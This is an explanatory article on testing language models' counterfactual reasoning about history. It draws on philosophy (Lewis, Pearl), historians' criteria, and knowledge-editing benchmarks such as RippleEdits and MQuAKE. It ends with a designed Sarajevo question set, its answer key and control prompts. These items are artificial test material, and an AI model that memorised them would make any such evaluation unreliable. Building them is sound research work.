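# Testing whether language models reason coherently about historical counterfactuals

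## What a historical counterfactual asks, and what a coherent answer is

A historical counterfactual is a question about what would have followed had some past event gone differently. Philosophers have argued for decades about what could make an answer true. Researchers now put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test whether the models can work out the effects of a change. For example, if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914, and Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary had still died in November 1916, aged 86, who would have succeeded him?

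In actual history, Karl, a great-nephew of the old emperor, took the throne in 1916. He did so only because Franz Ferdinand was shot. Mutschlechner's *The problem of the succession* explains that the court declared Franz Ferdinand heir presumptive in 1898, but that his children could not inherit because he had married a countess of lower rank than Habsburg dynastic law required. When he died at Sarajevo, the claim therefore passed to Karl, the eldest son of his late brother Otto. Without the assassination, Franz Ferdinand would still have been the heir in 1916, so "Franz Ferdinand" is the answer that follows from the question. A model that answers "Karl" is repeating what actually happened.

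The premise is the change that the question stipulates, here the archduke's survival. The point of divergence is the moment when the imagined history leaves the actual one, here 28 June 1914. A downstream consequence is anything later that would differ because of the premise. A tester could ask about many of these, including Franz Ferdinand's accession.

The answer "Karl", given without a reason, is a reversion, because it uses a fact of actual history that the premise has removed. An answer can also put Karl on the throne through argued convergence, which is a reasoned claim that history would have returned to much the same course. For example, Franz Ferdinand had a serious lung illness as a younger man, and in one such answer it returns and kills him in 1915. An answer like this should be judged as an argument.

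The opposite error is overreach, which means changing a fact that the premise gives no reason to change. Suppose the next question is who stands next in line behind the new emperor. Naming his son Maximilian, with no explanation, is overreach, because the events at Sarajevo did not affect the 1900 marriage settlement. The right answer is Karl. Since Karl is the wrong answer to the first question, a tester cannot catch reversions simply by searching for names from the real 1916.

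An answer is coherent when it is consistent with the premise, with the facts the premise leaves unchanged, and with the model's other answers. If the premise is that Franz Ferdinand left Sarajevo alive, a model that puts him on the throne in one reply and describes Karl's coronation in Budapest in December 1916 in another has contradicted itself, even if each reply reads well alone. An answer is accurate when it matches what would really have happened. Nobody knows whether Franz Ferdinand would have lived until the throne became vacant in November 1916, so nobody can be sure that the coherent answer is also accurate.

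### Stored knowledge and the prompt

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts these numbers until the program predicts well across an enormous body of writing, and facts that help with prediction end up encoded in the numbers. These encoded facts are the model's stored knowledge, often called "parametric knowledge" in the technical literature. The prompt is the text a user supplies. It does not change the stored numbers, but the model uses it together with the stored knowledge to produce a reply one piece at a time.

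For an ordinary question, a model's stored facts agree with the prompt, or the prompt doesn't address them. In a counterfactual, they conflict. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to override the stored fact that Paris is in France but still retrieve the closely related fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A model that discarded everything it had stored about Paris would do no better than one that ignored the premise. Yamin and colleagues describe two ways to fail, falling back on stored facts and following the prompt blindly. The first corresponds closely to reversion, and the second partly overlaps with overreach.

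They also point out that some premises are harder to connect to the question than others. If the premise moves Paris to Spain and the question is what language people speak in Paris, the connection is explicit. In the Eiffel Tower case, Paris does not appear in the question, so the model must first recall where the tower is before it can apply the premise. The Sarajevo question, "Who succeeds Franz Joseph?", is also of the harder kind, because Franz Ferdinand does not appear in it. The model has to recall that he was the heir, keep the rules of succession and the date of Franz Joseph's death, and set aside the actual successor, whose accession its training text will have repeatedly paired with that date.

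### Which facts survive the premise

Deciding which facts to keep is an old problem in philosophy, which Dohrn's *Counterfactual Conditionals* traces to Nelson Goodman's work in the 1940s. One example is a dry match that nobody struck. "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" seems true, but only with background facts added, such as that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. We can't add every true fact, because it is also true that the match did not light. If we keep that fact along with the oxygen and the rest, it follows that the match, if struck, must have been wet.

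Reversion has the same form. Karl became emperor in 1916. If we keep that fact while supposing that the archduke survived Sarajevo, something else must have removed him as heir before then. Goodman's rule was to keep only the facts that would still hold if the premise were true. He saw that this is circular, because identifying those facts requires answering another counterfactual.

David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gave what became the standard account in philosophy of when a counterfactual is true. A possible world is a way the world could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is more like the actual world, overall, than any world with A and without C. When A concerns a particular time, this usually means keeping the actual past up to shortly before that time, making the smallest change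 that allows A to happen, and letting events follow the actual laws of nature from there.

The smallest change is easy to find in the Sarajevo case. The archduke's route had changed that morning and nobody told the drivers, so the cars had to turn round, and they stalled close to the gunman. It is enough to suppose that someone told them. Everything earlier stays as it was, including the declaration of 1898 and the marriage of 1900, so a person reasoning from the premise may rely on it, but they may not assume that later facts still hold.

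The phrase "more like the actual world" hides a trap, and the philosopher Kit Fine found it. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. A world in which the signal dies in the wire is far more like ours than one laid waste by missiles, so it looks as though Lewis must say that there would have been no war. Lewis replied with a ranking of what counts towards likeness, from most to least important:

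1. avoiding large, widespread breaches of the actual laws of nature;
2. having as large a region of space and time as possible that matches the actual world exactly;
3. avoiding even small, local breaches of law;
4. approximate resemblance in particular facts, which counts for little or nothing.

The world where the signal dies needs an extra small breach of law, and it still resembles the actual world only approximately, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and the wire is slightly warm. So the war world is closer. The fourth item in Lewis's ranking is the one that matters for history, because it gives almost no weight to resemblance after the point of divergence. A return to the actual course of events also needs a cause of its own. The answer "Karl" therefore can't be defended just by saying that an imagined 1916 should resemble the real 1916 as far as possible.

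The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) likens Lewis's ranking to curve-fitting, in which he first looked at which counterfactuals sound true and then chose weights to match. It also gives cases that the weights do not handle. In one, you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds right, but it holds fixed the result of the toss, a chance event that came after the point where you would have bet. The date of Franz Joseph's death raises the same problem, because he died after Sarajevo and the assassination may have affected when. The question avoids this problem by stipulating the date.

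Lewis also thought that the answer to some counterfactual questions depends on context. It can be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, but not both in the same context. Two models can therefore give different answers and both be coherent, but a model that gives both answers in the same context is incoherent.

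### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines counterfactuals using a causal model instead of similarity between worlds. The model has background conditions that it does not explain, variables that it does, and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the other variables and the background. The value Y would have had if X had been x is the value Y takes when the equation for X is replaced with "X = x". When there is evidence about what actually happened, the calculation has three steps: infer the background from the evidence (abduction), replace the equation for X (action), and compute Y in the altered model (prediction).

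A toy model of the Sarajevo assassination needs three variables. S is whether Franz Ferdinand survives the day, which depends on the chance events of that morning. L is whether he would live until November 1916 if he survived the day. E is the next emperor, who is Franz Ferdinand if S and L both hold and Karl otherwise.

The first step updates on the historical record. Franz Ferdinand died and Karl reigned, so the accidents went badly. The record provides almost no evidence about L, because a man who dies in June 1914 leaves no trace of what his health would have been in 1916. The second step deletes the equation for S and sets S to "survives". The third step computes E. The probability that Franz Ferdinand becomes emperor equals the probability of L, which is the chance that a man of 50 lives another two and a half years. That probability is high, though nobody can check the exact figure.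 Answering "Karl" without qualification amounts to skipping the second step.

Lewis and Pearl agree on a question like this, and Pearl notes that his procedure can be restated in terms of possible worlds, given the right measure of similarity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the field as fiercely divided and gives counterexamples to Pearl as well. For example, suppose lighting a cannon causes a flash and a bang, but nobody lit it, so there was neither. "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang" sounds true, but Pearl's method sets the flash directly and leaves the cannon unlit, so it predicts no bang. Premises that are symptoms of something else are risky for the same reason.

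### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

Pearl's second step is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside, whereas an observer only learns that it has that value. Lucas and Kemp give an everyday numerical example in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*. Someone cooks bacon on 90% of occasions. Bacon sets off the smoke alarm 90% of the time, and nothing else sets it off. How likely is it that there was bacon?

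| What one supposes | Chance of bacon |
|---|---|
| One observes that the alarm is silent | about 47% |
| Someone disables the alarm beforehand | 90% |
| The alarm did sound; what if someone had disabled it? | 100% |

If the alarm is silent without having been disabled, that is evidence against bacon. Disabling the alarm gives no evidence either way, so the chance of bacon stays the same. In the last row the alarm actually sounded, which proves there was bacon, and disabling the alarm would not have changed that. A historical counterfactual is a question of this last type, because it combines an intervention with everything the record shows about the occasion.

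English verbs mark part of the difference. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Pearl explains that the first sentence keeps Kennedy's death fixed and adds information about it, while the second reruns history and leaves open whether he dies. A test question with the wrong verb form would therefore fail to test counterfactual reasoning. If asked who became emperor of Austria in 1916 if Gavrilo Princip, the Sarajevo gunman, *didn't* shoot the archduke, a careful reader should answer "Karl", because someone else evidently shot the archduke.

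Backtracking is reasoning from the premise to its earlier causes. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (Bennett, 1984) gives the example that if Adlai Stevenson had been President in 1953, he would have won the election of 1952. Lewis's standard reading and Pearl's method both keep the past unchanged. Bennett wants to allow both directions at once, and Lucas and Kemp built their model partly because people sometimes reason backwards. A test question therefore has to make clear how the change came about, or a model that backtracks will look incoherent when it has only read the premise differently.

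### One run of history

The last row of the bacon table was easy to fill in because the example came with its own rules, which history does not. Pearl gives a similar case from medicine, where no experiment can find the fraction of recovered patients who would have stayed ill without the drug, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without it. A trial on many patients does at least measure the drug's average effect, but July 1914 happened only once, and there is no group of comparable cases to average over.

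Even unlimited experiments would not always answer a counterfactual question. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) describes a player who wins a dollar for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. A thousand trials would show only that heads and tails each win half the time. Yet a player who has just won can say with certainty, "Had I acted differently I would have lost," because the player knows how that toss fell and how the game pays out. The essay *What is a counterfactual* uses dice to make a similar point. To replay a game with one move changed, one must know whether the replay gets the same roll.

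Some researchers avoid this problem by using artificial data, for which the correct answer is known. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) applies Pearl's framework to language models in this way. Nobody has the equations for 1914, or knows which chance events would have turned out the same way. A tester can still grade coherence, though how firmly depends on the question. The emperor's successor follows from a family tree and a marriage settlement, neither of which the premise changes. Nothing so definite determines whether the great powers would have gone to war anyway, so two historians, or two models, could give opposite answers without either being incoherent.

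## Choosing the change to history

A tester first has to choose a counterfactual premise, and most of the premises that come to mind are bad. Historians have long complained about this, and many of them think counterfactual history is worthless. Their complaints help to explain the standards that other scholars later drew up.

### The case against asking "what if"

The British historians E. H. Carr and E. P. Thompson both dismissed counterfactuals, Carr as parlour games and Thompson as "unhistorical shit". *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) gives Carr's reasons: the choice of turning point is arbitrary, the story of what followed is speculation, and historians tend to tell the story that suits their own views.

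Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, argued at greater length in *Altered Pasts* that historians work by rules of evidence, and that events that never happened leave almost no evidence to apply those rules to. Evans often criticised Niall Ferguson's suggestion that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, Germany would have won and Europe might have come to look something like today's European Union. Evans replied that nothing in the record shows that Germany would have wanted less if Britain had stood aside.

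The legal scholar Sunstein, in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, argues that historians can't avoid counterfactuals, because anyone who names a cause is also saying what would have happened without it. Evans calls the violence of Hitler's storm troopers the key factor in the Nazis' rise, which implies that without it they might not have come to power. Adding "probably" weakens the claim but leaves it counterfactual. Levy accepts this for all causal claims except those that say only that X was enough to bring about Y. Such a claim implies nothing about a world without X, since something else might also have been enough.

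The reply applies to models too. If a model says that the First World War could not have happened without the Sarajevo assassination, that claim implies that the war would not have happened if the archduke had lived. Evans's point about evidence is mainly a problem for testing accuracy, and a test of coherence can still work. Carr's point about arbitrary and self-serving choices is a more serious problem, because a tester can also choose a premise because it leads to the answer they expect.

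### Six criteria

In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. Virmajoki (2020) discusses each of them in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. Tetlock and Belkin wrote the criteria for scholars defending a claim about the past, so each needs some adapting before it is useful for writing a test.

A counterfactual should first make clear what changes and what is supposed to follow. If there is no oatmeal in the kitchen because the children finished it, their parent will eat bread instead, but if nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either. Levy lists several ways the archduke could have survived at Sarajevo. The gunman, Princip, could have missed, missed the archduke but killed his wife, or never fired after the failed bomb attack earlier that day, or nobody could have attacked at all. Austria-Hungary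 might have reacted differently to each. "No war" is just as vague, since it could mean no war with Serbia or no world war, that summer or for several years. A test item should therefore state how the change came about, which outcome the question is about, and by which date.

The assumptions leading from the premise to the consequence must also be compatible with the premise and with each other, a requirement called cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways. Levy mentions that one could possibly avoid this problem by supposing that laws or political pressure blocked only the railways.

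Testers, too, can overlook how a change to history affects the event they ask about. One example is the question "If Nixon had won the 1960 election, how would he have responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba?" Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that a President Nixon might well have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If that had toppled Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to. A model that replies "there might have been no missiles" has noticed a consequence of the premise that the question's writer missed.

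The third criterion is to change as few well-established facts as possible. Levy recommends near misses, especially those that reverse an outcome that was itself unlikely. A failed assassination at Sarajevo qualifies, because the plot had more chances to fail than to succeed. So do Al Gore winning the 2000 presidential election, a Persian victory over the much smaller Greek fleet at Salamis in 480 BC, and a German victory on the Marne in September 1914. A democratic Soviet Union by 1945 does not qualify, because whatever could have produced it would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effects of democracy alone. This criterion is especially useful for testing, because a small, late change leaves the rest of the historical record intact for the grader to check answers against.

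Fourth, the assumptions should fit well-established theory. Ferguson also claimed that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War. He thought that if the army had gained the 300,000 men General Ludendorff wanted in 1913, Germany's leaders would have felt safer and behaved with more restraint. Lebow finds no grounds for this. A bigger army could just as easily have made them more confident of winning, and if France and Russia had each expanded by half as much, the German general staff would have been in the same position as before. Levy admits that the study of international relations has very few established laws. A tester does better to rely on things like rules of succession and constitutions, which few people dispute, than on theories of why states go to war.

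The fifth criterion applies the same requirement to statistics. For example, Jay Winter's study of British losses in the First World War used prewar life insurance data to project how many people in each age group would have died between 1914 and 1918 in peacetime, then compared the projection with actual deaths. Questions about that projection can be answered within a margin of error, but few political questions can. Levy asks what statistics could settle whether a President Gore would have invaded Iraq, and concludes that other kinds of evidence have to count as well.

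Tetlock and Belkin's last criterion is projectability. The assumptions must have further implications that someone can check in the actual world, which is meant to weed out generalisations that hold by accident. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that historians do this by writing down what they expect unopened archives to contain and then looking. One historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being a problem in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Later archival finds showed that the debts kept causing diplomatic friction for decades. The succession rule behind the Sarajevo question easily meets the projectability criterion, because it shaped what actually happened in 1916.

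### How far ahead to ask

Levy treats the last two criteria as part of the fourth and adds others, including that predictions should be short-term. Lebow shows why with a deliberately extravagant example in which Mozart lives to 65 and the world wars never happen. Mozart has to survive and invent a new style, other artists have to take it up, Romanticism has to fade as a result, and the change in the arts has to calm European nationalism. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%, and with eight steps it would be under half a percent.

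The same arithmetic applies to a grader's answer key. If the key depends on five uncertain steps, it almost certainly doesn't describe what would have happened, and a model that departs from it at the second step may still be coherent.

People in the imagined history also react to the change, and their reactions can bring events back to the original course. Many accounts blame the escalation of the Vietnam War partly on a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you missed one, another would come along soon. The next one could have been another attack, or the United States could have deliberately provoked an incident. Levy calls such developments redirecting counterfactuals and wants every analyst to look for them. He also wants analysts to compare any counterfactual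 with its strongest rival, judging both by the same criteria.

### Plausible worlds and miracles

Lebow thinks these criteria are too restrictive. Theories of international relations are mostly about large structures, such as whether a state is democratic or how power is divided among states, and small accidents don't change those. The small, believable changes are assassinations, illnesses and undelivered messages, which no theory of politics covers. Requiring both good theory and minimal change therefore leaves very little to study. He also objects to Ferguson's rule that only alternatives people at the time considered and wrote down are worth considering. That rule would exclude the archduke's car staying on its planned route, which nobody at the time was considering as an option.

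His own list of eight criteria keeps versions of the first four. It drops the requirements for statistical support and checkable implications, and on theory he asks only that authors state which assumptions they rely on. He says the list is good for spotting poor counterfactuals but can't prove that a good one is true.

Lebow also separates plausible-world counterfactuals, which start from something that could realistically have happened, from miracle counterfactuals, which don't have to. His examples of miracles include Bosnians who are dolphins and a Cold War without nuclear weapons, which would require undoing about a century of science and politics. Miracles can still be useful. Lebow uses the dolphins to ask whether NATO would have intervened sooner for victims it found more sympathetic. Virmajoki also defends far-fetched premises when they reveal a cause, but grants that they are harder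 to evaluate because history has nothing comparable.

When testing models, a miracle premise can work for a question about a single narrow consequence, but a question about the course of events needs a plausible premise because its answer depends on much more of the imagined world. The Eiffel Tower question has a miracle premise, Paris being in Italy, but its answer is still clear because it needs only one other fact. Asking how French politics would have developed with Paris in Italy would be hopeless. Sunstein similarly argues that Hitler might have won the war with mobile phones, but that a 1940s world with mobile phones would be so different that it is hard to say anything about it.

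### "The war would have come anyway"

A model asked about 1914 without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand may answer that a world war would have broken out anyway. This could be reversion to the actual history, or it could be convergence that the model can support with an argument. Scholars have defended convergence in such cases. Paul Schroeder argued that avoiding the First World War would have taken too many changes, each too difficult to make. Frank Harvey argued that a President Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too, based on evidence about Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence. A grader who marks every such conclusion as an error will therefore penalize some well-reasoned answers.

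Levy and Lebow disagree about 1914. Lebow argues that without the assassination, Russia's growing strength would have forced the German army by 1917 to drop its plan for a quick offensive against France and adopt a defensive strategy, making war much less likely. Levy finds this forecast plausible, but thinks German leaders would therefore have foreseen it too and had every reason to fight before it came true.

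A grader can check whether an answer, like Levy's argument, accepts that the archduke is alive and gives a cause for the war that still exists in the imagined world. An answer in which Austria-Hungary sends Serbia its ultimatum of July 1914 with no new provocation is reversion, because the ultimatum was a response to the archduke's murder. An answer that mentions only alliances and arms races falls somewhere in between. Levy describes a "powder keg" model, in which an outcome needs both the standing conditions and a spark, and this answer leaves out the spark.

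Dates are also a good clue. Levy's argument makes war likely at some point in the next few years, but gives no reason to expect it in the first week of August 1914. A model that puts the outbreak in that week, with the same countries joining in the same order, is probably copying what actually happened.

When the text alone doesn't show whether a model's conclusion depends on its stated argument, the tester can remove the cause that the model gave. If the model says that Germany would have attacked out of fear of Russia's growing army, the tester can ask again, adding that Russia's rearmament collapsed in 1915. A model that was relying on its argument should now rate war as less likely or give another reason for it. If it predicts the same war with the same confidence and gives no new reason, its conclusion didn't depend on the argument.

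A well-argued claim that history would have reached the same outcome despite the change can still be overconfident. Mukharji and Zeckhauser describe an "explanation bias" in historical writing, where hindsight leads writers to treat a plausible cause as a probable one. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts saw more room for other outcomes in the Cuban missile crisis when asked how it could have gone differently than when asked at what point its peaceful end became inevitable. Language models learn from histories written in hindsight, so a model may call an outcome inevitable more because of the tone of its sources than because of any argument. A grader can accept a model's reasoning and still mark it down for overconfidence.

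### Accepting or rejecting a premise

A tester can run a candidate through five steps:

1. Write down the event that changes, its date and what made it go differently. If there is no such event, reject the premise, or keep it only for a narrow question of the Eiffel Tower kind.
2. Check that the alternative could easily have happened.
3. List the facts that the question takes for granted, and check that the premise leaves them standing.
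4. Find at least one downstream consequence that differs from actual history and follows in a few steps from a rule that few people dispute.
5. Look for the best argument that history would have returned to its course. If it is a strong one, either stipulate something that blocks it or grade that question on its reasoning.

One suitable premise is that Al Gore won the 2000 election. The change has a specific place and date, a few disputed ballots in Florida in November 2000, and the result could easily have gone the other way. The premise leaves the Democratic ticket as it was, so a tester can ask who would have been vice president in March 2003. The answer is Joe Lieberman, Gore's running mate, and "Dick Cheney" is a reversion to actual history. Asking what Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would have advised Gore fails the third step, because Gore would have picked his own cabinet. Given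 Harvey's argument, the question of whether Gore would have invaded Iraq falls under the fifth step, so the grader should score the reasoning without treating either answer as correct.

One remaining drawback is that a model may have picked up a ready-made opinion about President Gore and Iraq from online discussions. American elections are among the most popular subjects on the Reddit forum HistoryWhatIf, which has 165,000 members according to History News Network's *So Ductile Is History in the Hands of Man!* This is less of a risk for the question about the vice president.

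The democratic Soviet Union of 1945 fails at the first step because no single event would have produced it. It also fails at the third. Asking whether the Cold War would still have happened assumes that the Soviet Union came out of the Second World War as a superpower facing the United States, and nobody can say whether a country with such a different history would have. A theorist could still use the premise to explore an idea, such as whether two superpowers are bound to clash whatever their form of government, but a tester could not tell a coherent answer from an incoherent one.

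## Writing the questions and counting the errors

Testing how a model reasons from a premise takes more than one question. Suppose a model is told that Franz Ferdinand survived Sarajevo and correctly names him as the emperor in 1916. It may have worked out the succession, or it may change its answer to any question that starts with "what if". To find out which, a tester also has to ask about things the premise doesn't affect, and decide before asking any of the questions which answers should change.

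### Tests built for edited models

This way of sorting questions comes from research on knowledge editing, which means changing a fact stored in a model without retraining the whole model. Early tests checked that the model could repeat the new fact and that unrelated facts had not changed. In 2023 two groups objected that these tests ignored the consequences of the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called those consequences ripple effects. For example, if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model should also place the Colosseum in France. Their test, RippleEdits, has six categories of question, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the singer Prince a false sibling called Nicholas Carminowe.

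| Category | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe also has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Rogers Nelson, the same man under his full name, has Carminowe as a sibling |
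| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The first four rows test whether the change spreads far enough, and the last two test whether it spreads too far. To generate questions in bulk, Cohen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, such as "mother" and "capital", that specify which other relations depend on each. For instance, changing someone's mother also changes their aunts and uncles.

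The last row of the table shows how hard this sorting can be. Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same, but one of the hand-written rules gives a person the mother of their new sibling, so Carminowe's mother would become Prince's mother too. Both answers are defensible, because the edit does not specify how the two men came to be siblings. A historical premise that states its point of divergence avoids much of this ambiguity.

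The other test of 2023 was MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Each question depends on a chain of two to four facts, at least one of which has changed. Some changes are real, such as the British Prime Minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, which also changes the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Others are invented and often odd. In one example, the engineer James Watt created the film robot WALL-E, and the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, has its headquarters in Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in, and the answer changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

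Zhong and colleagues kept only invented changes that altered the final answer, so their main score can't detect when a model changes answers that should stay the same. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) partly makes up for this by scoring the unedited facts in each chain separately.

MQuAKE also shows why an answer key needs checking. Testers often use a subset of 3,000 cases and give the model the new facts from all of them together. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in 998 of these cases, a new fact from another case made the listed answer wrong. Zhong and colleagues repaired the subset in September 2024. With historical premises, the simplest way to avoid this problem is to put only one premise in each conversation.

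Researchers still use both tests to compare editing methods. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores in all six RippleEdits categories, and *ChainEdit* (2025) focuses on logical generalization, which it treats as the hardest of the six. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses RippleEdits as its main measure of how edits spread, in both wanted and unwanted ways.

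Others have moved beyond questions with one-word answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on made-up documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. A tester could do the same for Sarajevo by asking for a newspaper report of Franz Joseph's funeral, which would have to mention the new emperor.

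Slocum and colleagues also describe each false fact in several paragraphs, because a bare claim leaves too many questions open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. A tester can settle such questions in a historical premise too, but the model then no longer has to work out the consequences that the premise states.

### The Sarajevo questions

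The premise could read:

> Suppose that on 28 June 1914 someone had told Archduke Franz Ferdinand's drivers about the change to his route through Sarajevo, so that the cars never stalled near Gavrilo Princip, and the archduke and his wife left the city unhurt. Suppose also that Emperor Franz Joseph still died on 21 November 1916.

This wording gives the cause of the change, so a model doesn't need to look for an earlier one. It mentions the archduke's wife, Sophie, because Princip killed her too. It leaves out that Franz Ferdinand was the heir so that the model has to recall it.

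The tester then asks each of these questions in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.

| Type | Question | Actual history | Coherent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct consequence | Would Franz Ferdinand have been alive on 31 July 1914? | No | Yes |
| Direct consequence | Would Sophie have been alive on 31 July 1914? | No | Yes |
| Needs a stored fact | Who would have been heir to the throne on 31 July 1914? | Karl | Franz Ferdinand |
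| Needs a stored fact | Who would have succeeded Franz Joseph? | Karl | Franz Ferdinand |
| Needs a stored fact | Who would have been next in line on 22 November 1916? | Otto, Karl's son | Karl |
| Before the divergence | Whom had Franz Ferdinand married in 1900? | Sophie Chotek | Sophie Chotek |
| Before the divergence | Did a bomb injure people in the archduke's motorcade that morning? | Yes | Yes |
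| Later, no plausible link | On what date would the Panama Canal have opened to commerce? | 15 August 1914 | 15 August 1914 |
| Later, no plausible link | On what date in August 1914 would there have been a total solar eclipse? | 21 August | 21 August |
| Later, no plausible link | In which country would that canal have been? | Panama | Panama |
| Open | Would there have been a general European war by the end of 1918? | Yes | None; grade the reasons |

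The question about 22 November 1916 is especially useful because different mistakes lead to different names. The real heir that day was Otto, the four-year-old son of the new Emperor Karl, so the answer "Otto" counts as a reversion, while "Maximilian" counts as overreach.

Contemporaries could work out the right answer long before Sarajevo. In the week of the wedding, the British weekly The Spectator (1900) reported the archduke's oath not to claim the succession for his children and predicted that the crown would pass to his brother or, more probably, to his brother's son (Karl). Franz Ferdinand might have tried to undo the oath as emperor, so the question asks about the day after his accession.

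Some questions about the time before the divergence should cover events just before it. The failed bomb attack that morning is a good subject, because it injured people in the car behind the archduke's before the confusion over the route began. A model that describes a peaceful visit has therefore changed an event that the premise does not change.

Some simple-looking questions about the earlier period have two defensible answers. For example, "When did Franz Ferdinand become heir?" could be answered with 1896, when his father's death put him next in line, or 1898, when the court finally granted him the title. Miller (2014) explains in *Franz Ferdinand, Archduke of Austria-Este* that Franz Ferdinand had tuberculosis between those dates and that the court was preparing his brother for the throne.

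The Panama Canal question needs careful wording too. *Opening of the Canal* (1914), a newspaper report sent from Washington on 23 July, carries the American government's announcement that the canal would open to commerce on 15 August. Austria-Hungary did not declare war on Serbia until 28 July, so the date does not depend on the war. The war did affect the celebrations, since it stopped a fleet of international warships from making a planned passage in early 1915, according to the canal's own history, *End Of The Construction*. A question about the "official opening" would have a different answer, because President Wilson (1920), in *Proclamation 1570*, declared the canal officially and formally open only on 12 July 1920.

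The war touched so much of the world that few facts from after the summer of 1914 are safe for this purpose. Anything that depends on trade, travel or government spending could have gone differently without it. RippleEdits has a similar gap. Cohen and colleagues did not test distant facts, such as whether the population of Poland stays the same when the capital of France is changed, because they saw no automatic way to decide which facts an edit should affect. For history, the tester has to decide this by hand and write down the reason. The eclipse is the safest item in the table, since no human decision could have changed it.

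The question about a general war can't have an answer key. Miller writes that Franz Ferdinand thought the monarchy needed peace to survive and resisted repeated calls for a preventive war from Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff. But Franz Ferdinand also secured Conrad's reappointment in 1912, and he saw the First Balkan War as a chance to intervene against Serbia, with Russia's agreement and Germany's support. A model can use this record to argue for either outcome, so the grader scores only its reasons and stated uncertainty. The grading rules in *The Illusion of What If* (2026) limit the score of any answer that drifts from its premise or is too confident about speculation.

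*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests whether a model can answer as if an event had not happened. It includes some useful rules for writing questions whose answers should change under the counterfactual. Each question must have two different right answers, depending on whether the event happened, and its wording must not hint at which one applies. The writer should also avoid facts that have changed back and forth. The remaining questions need the same right answer whether or not the premise holds.

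### Controls

A tester should first ask every question without the premise, such as "Who succeeded Franz Joseph in 1916?" If the model can't name Karl, its answer under the premise can't show whether it would have reverted. The tester must also check the facts that connect the premise to the answer, such as who was heir in early June 1914 and whether Franz Ferdinand's children could inherit. If a model answers "Maximilian" because it never learned about the marriage settlement, the error comes from missing knowledge rather than incoherence. Both tests of 2023 used such filters. Zhong and colleagues dropped any chain containing a fact that their main test model, GPT-J, could not recall.

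Filtering leaves different models with different sets of questions. In RippleEdits, the share of questions left after filtering ranged from 29% for GPT-2 on recent facts to 94% for the much larger GPT-3 on popular facts. A fair comparison between two models should use only the questions that both can answer without the premise, and report how many there are.

The second control is an irrelevant premise of about the same length and form: "Suppose that on 28 June 1914 a bakery in Lisbon had closed an hour early." Every answer should now match actual history, so Karl should succeed in 1916. A model that answers "Franz Ferdinand" has probably learned to give surprising answers to questions of this kind. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) guarded against a similar problem while training a model to accept any false fact placed in a marked part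 of its prompt. They mixed in prompts where that part was missing, empty or unrelated to the question, and trained the model to answer those as the original model would.

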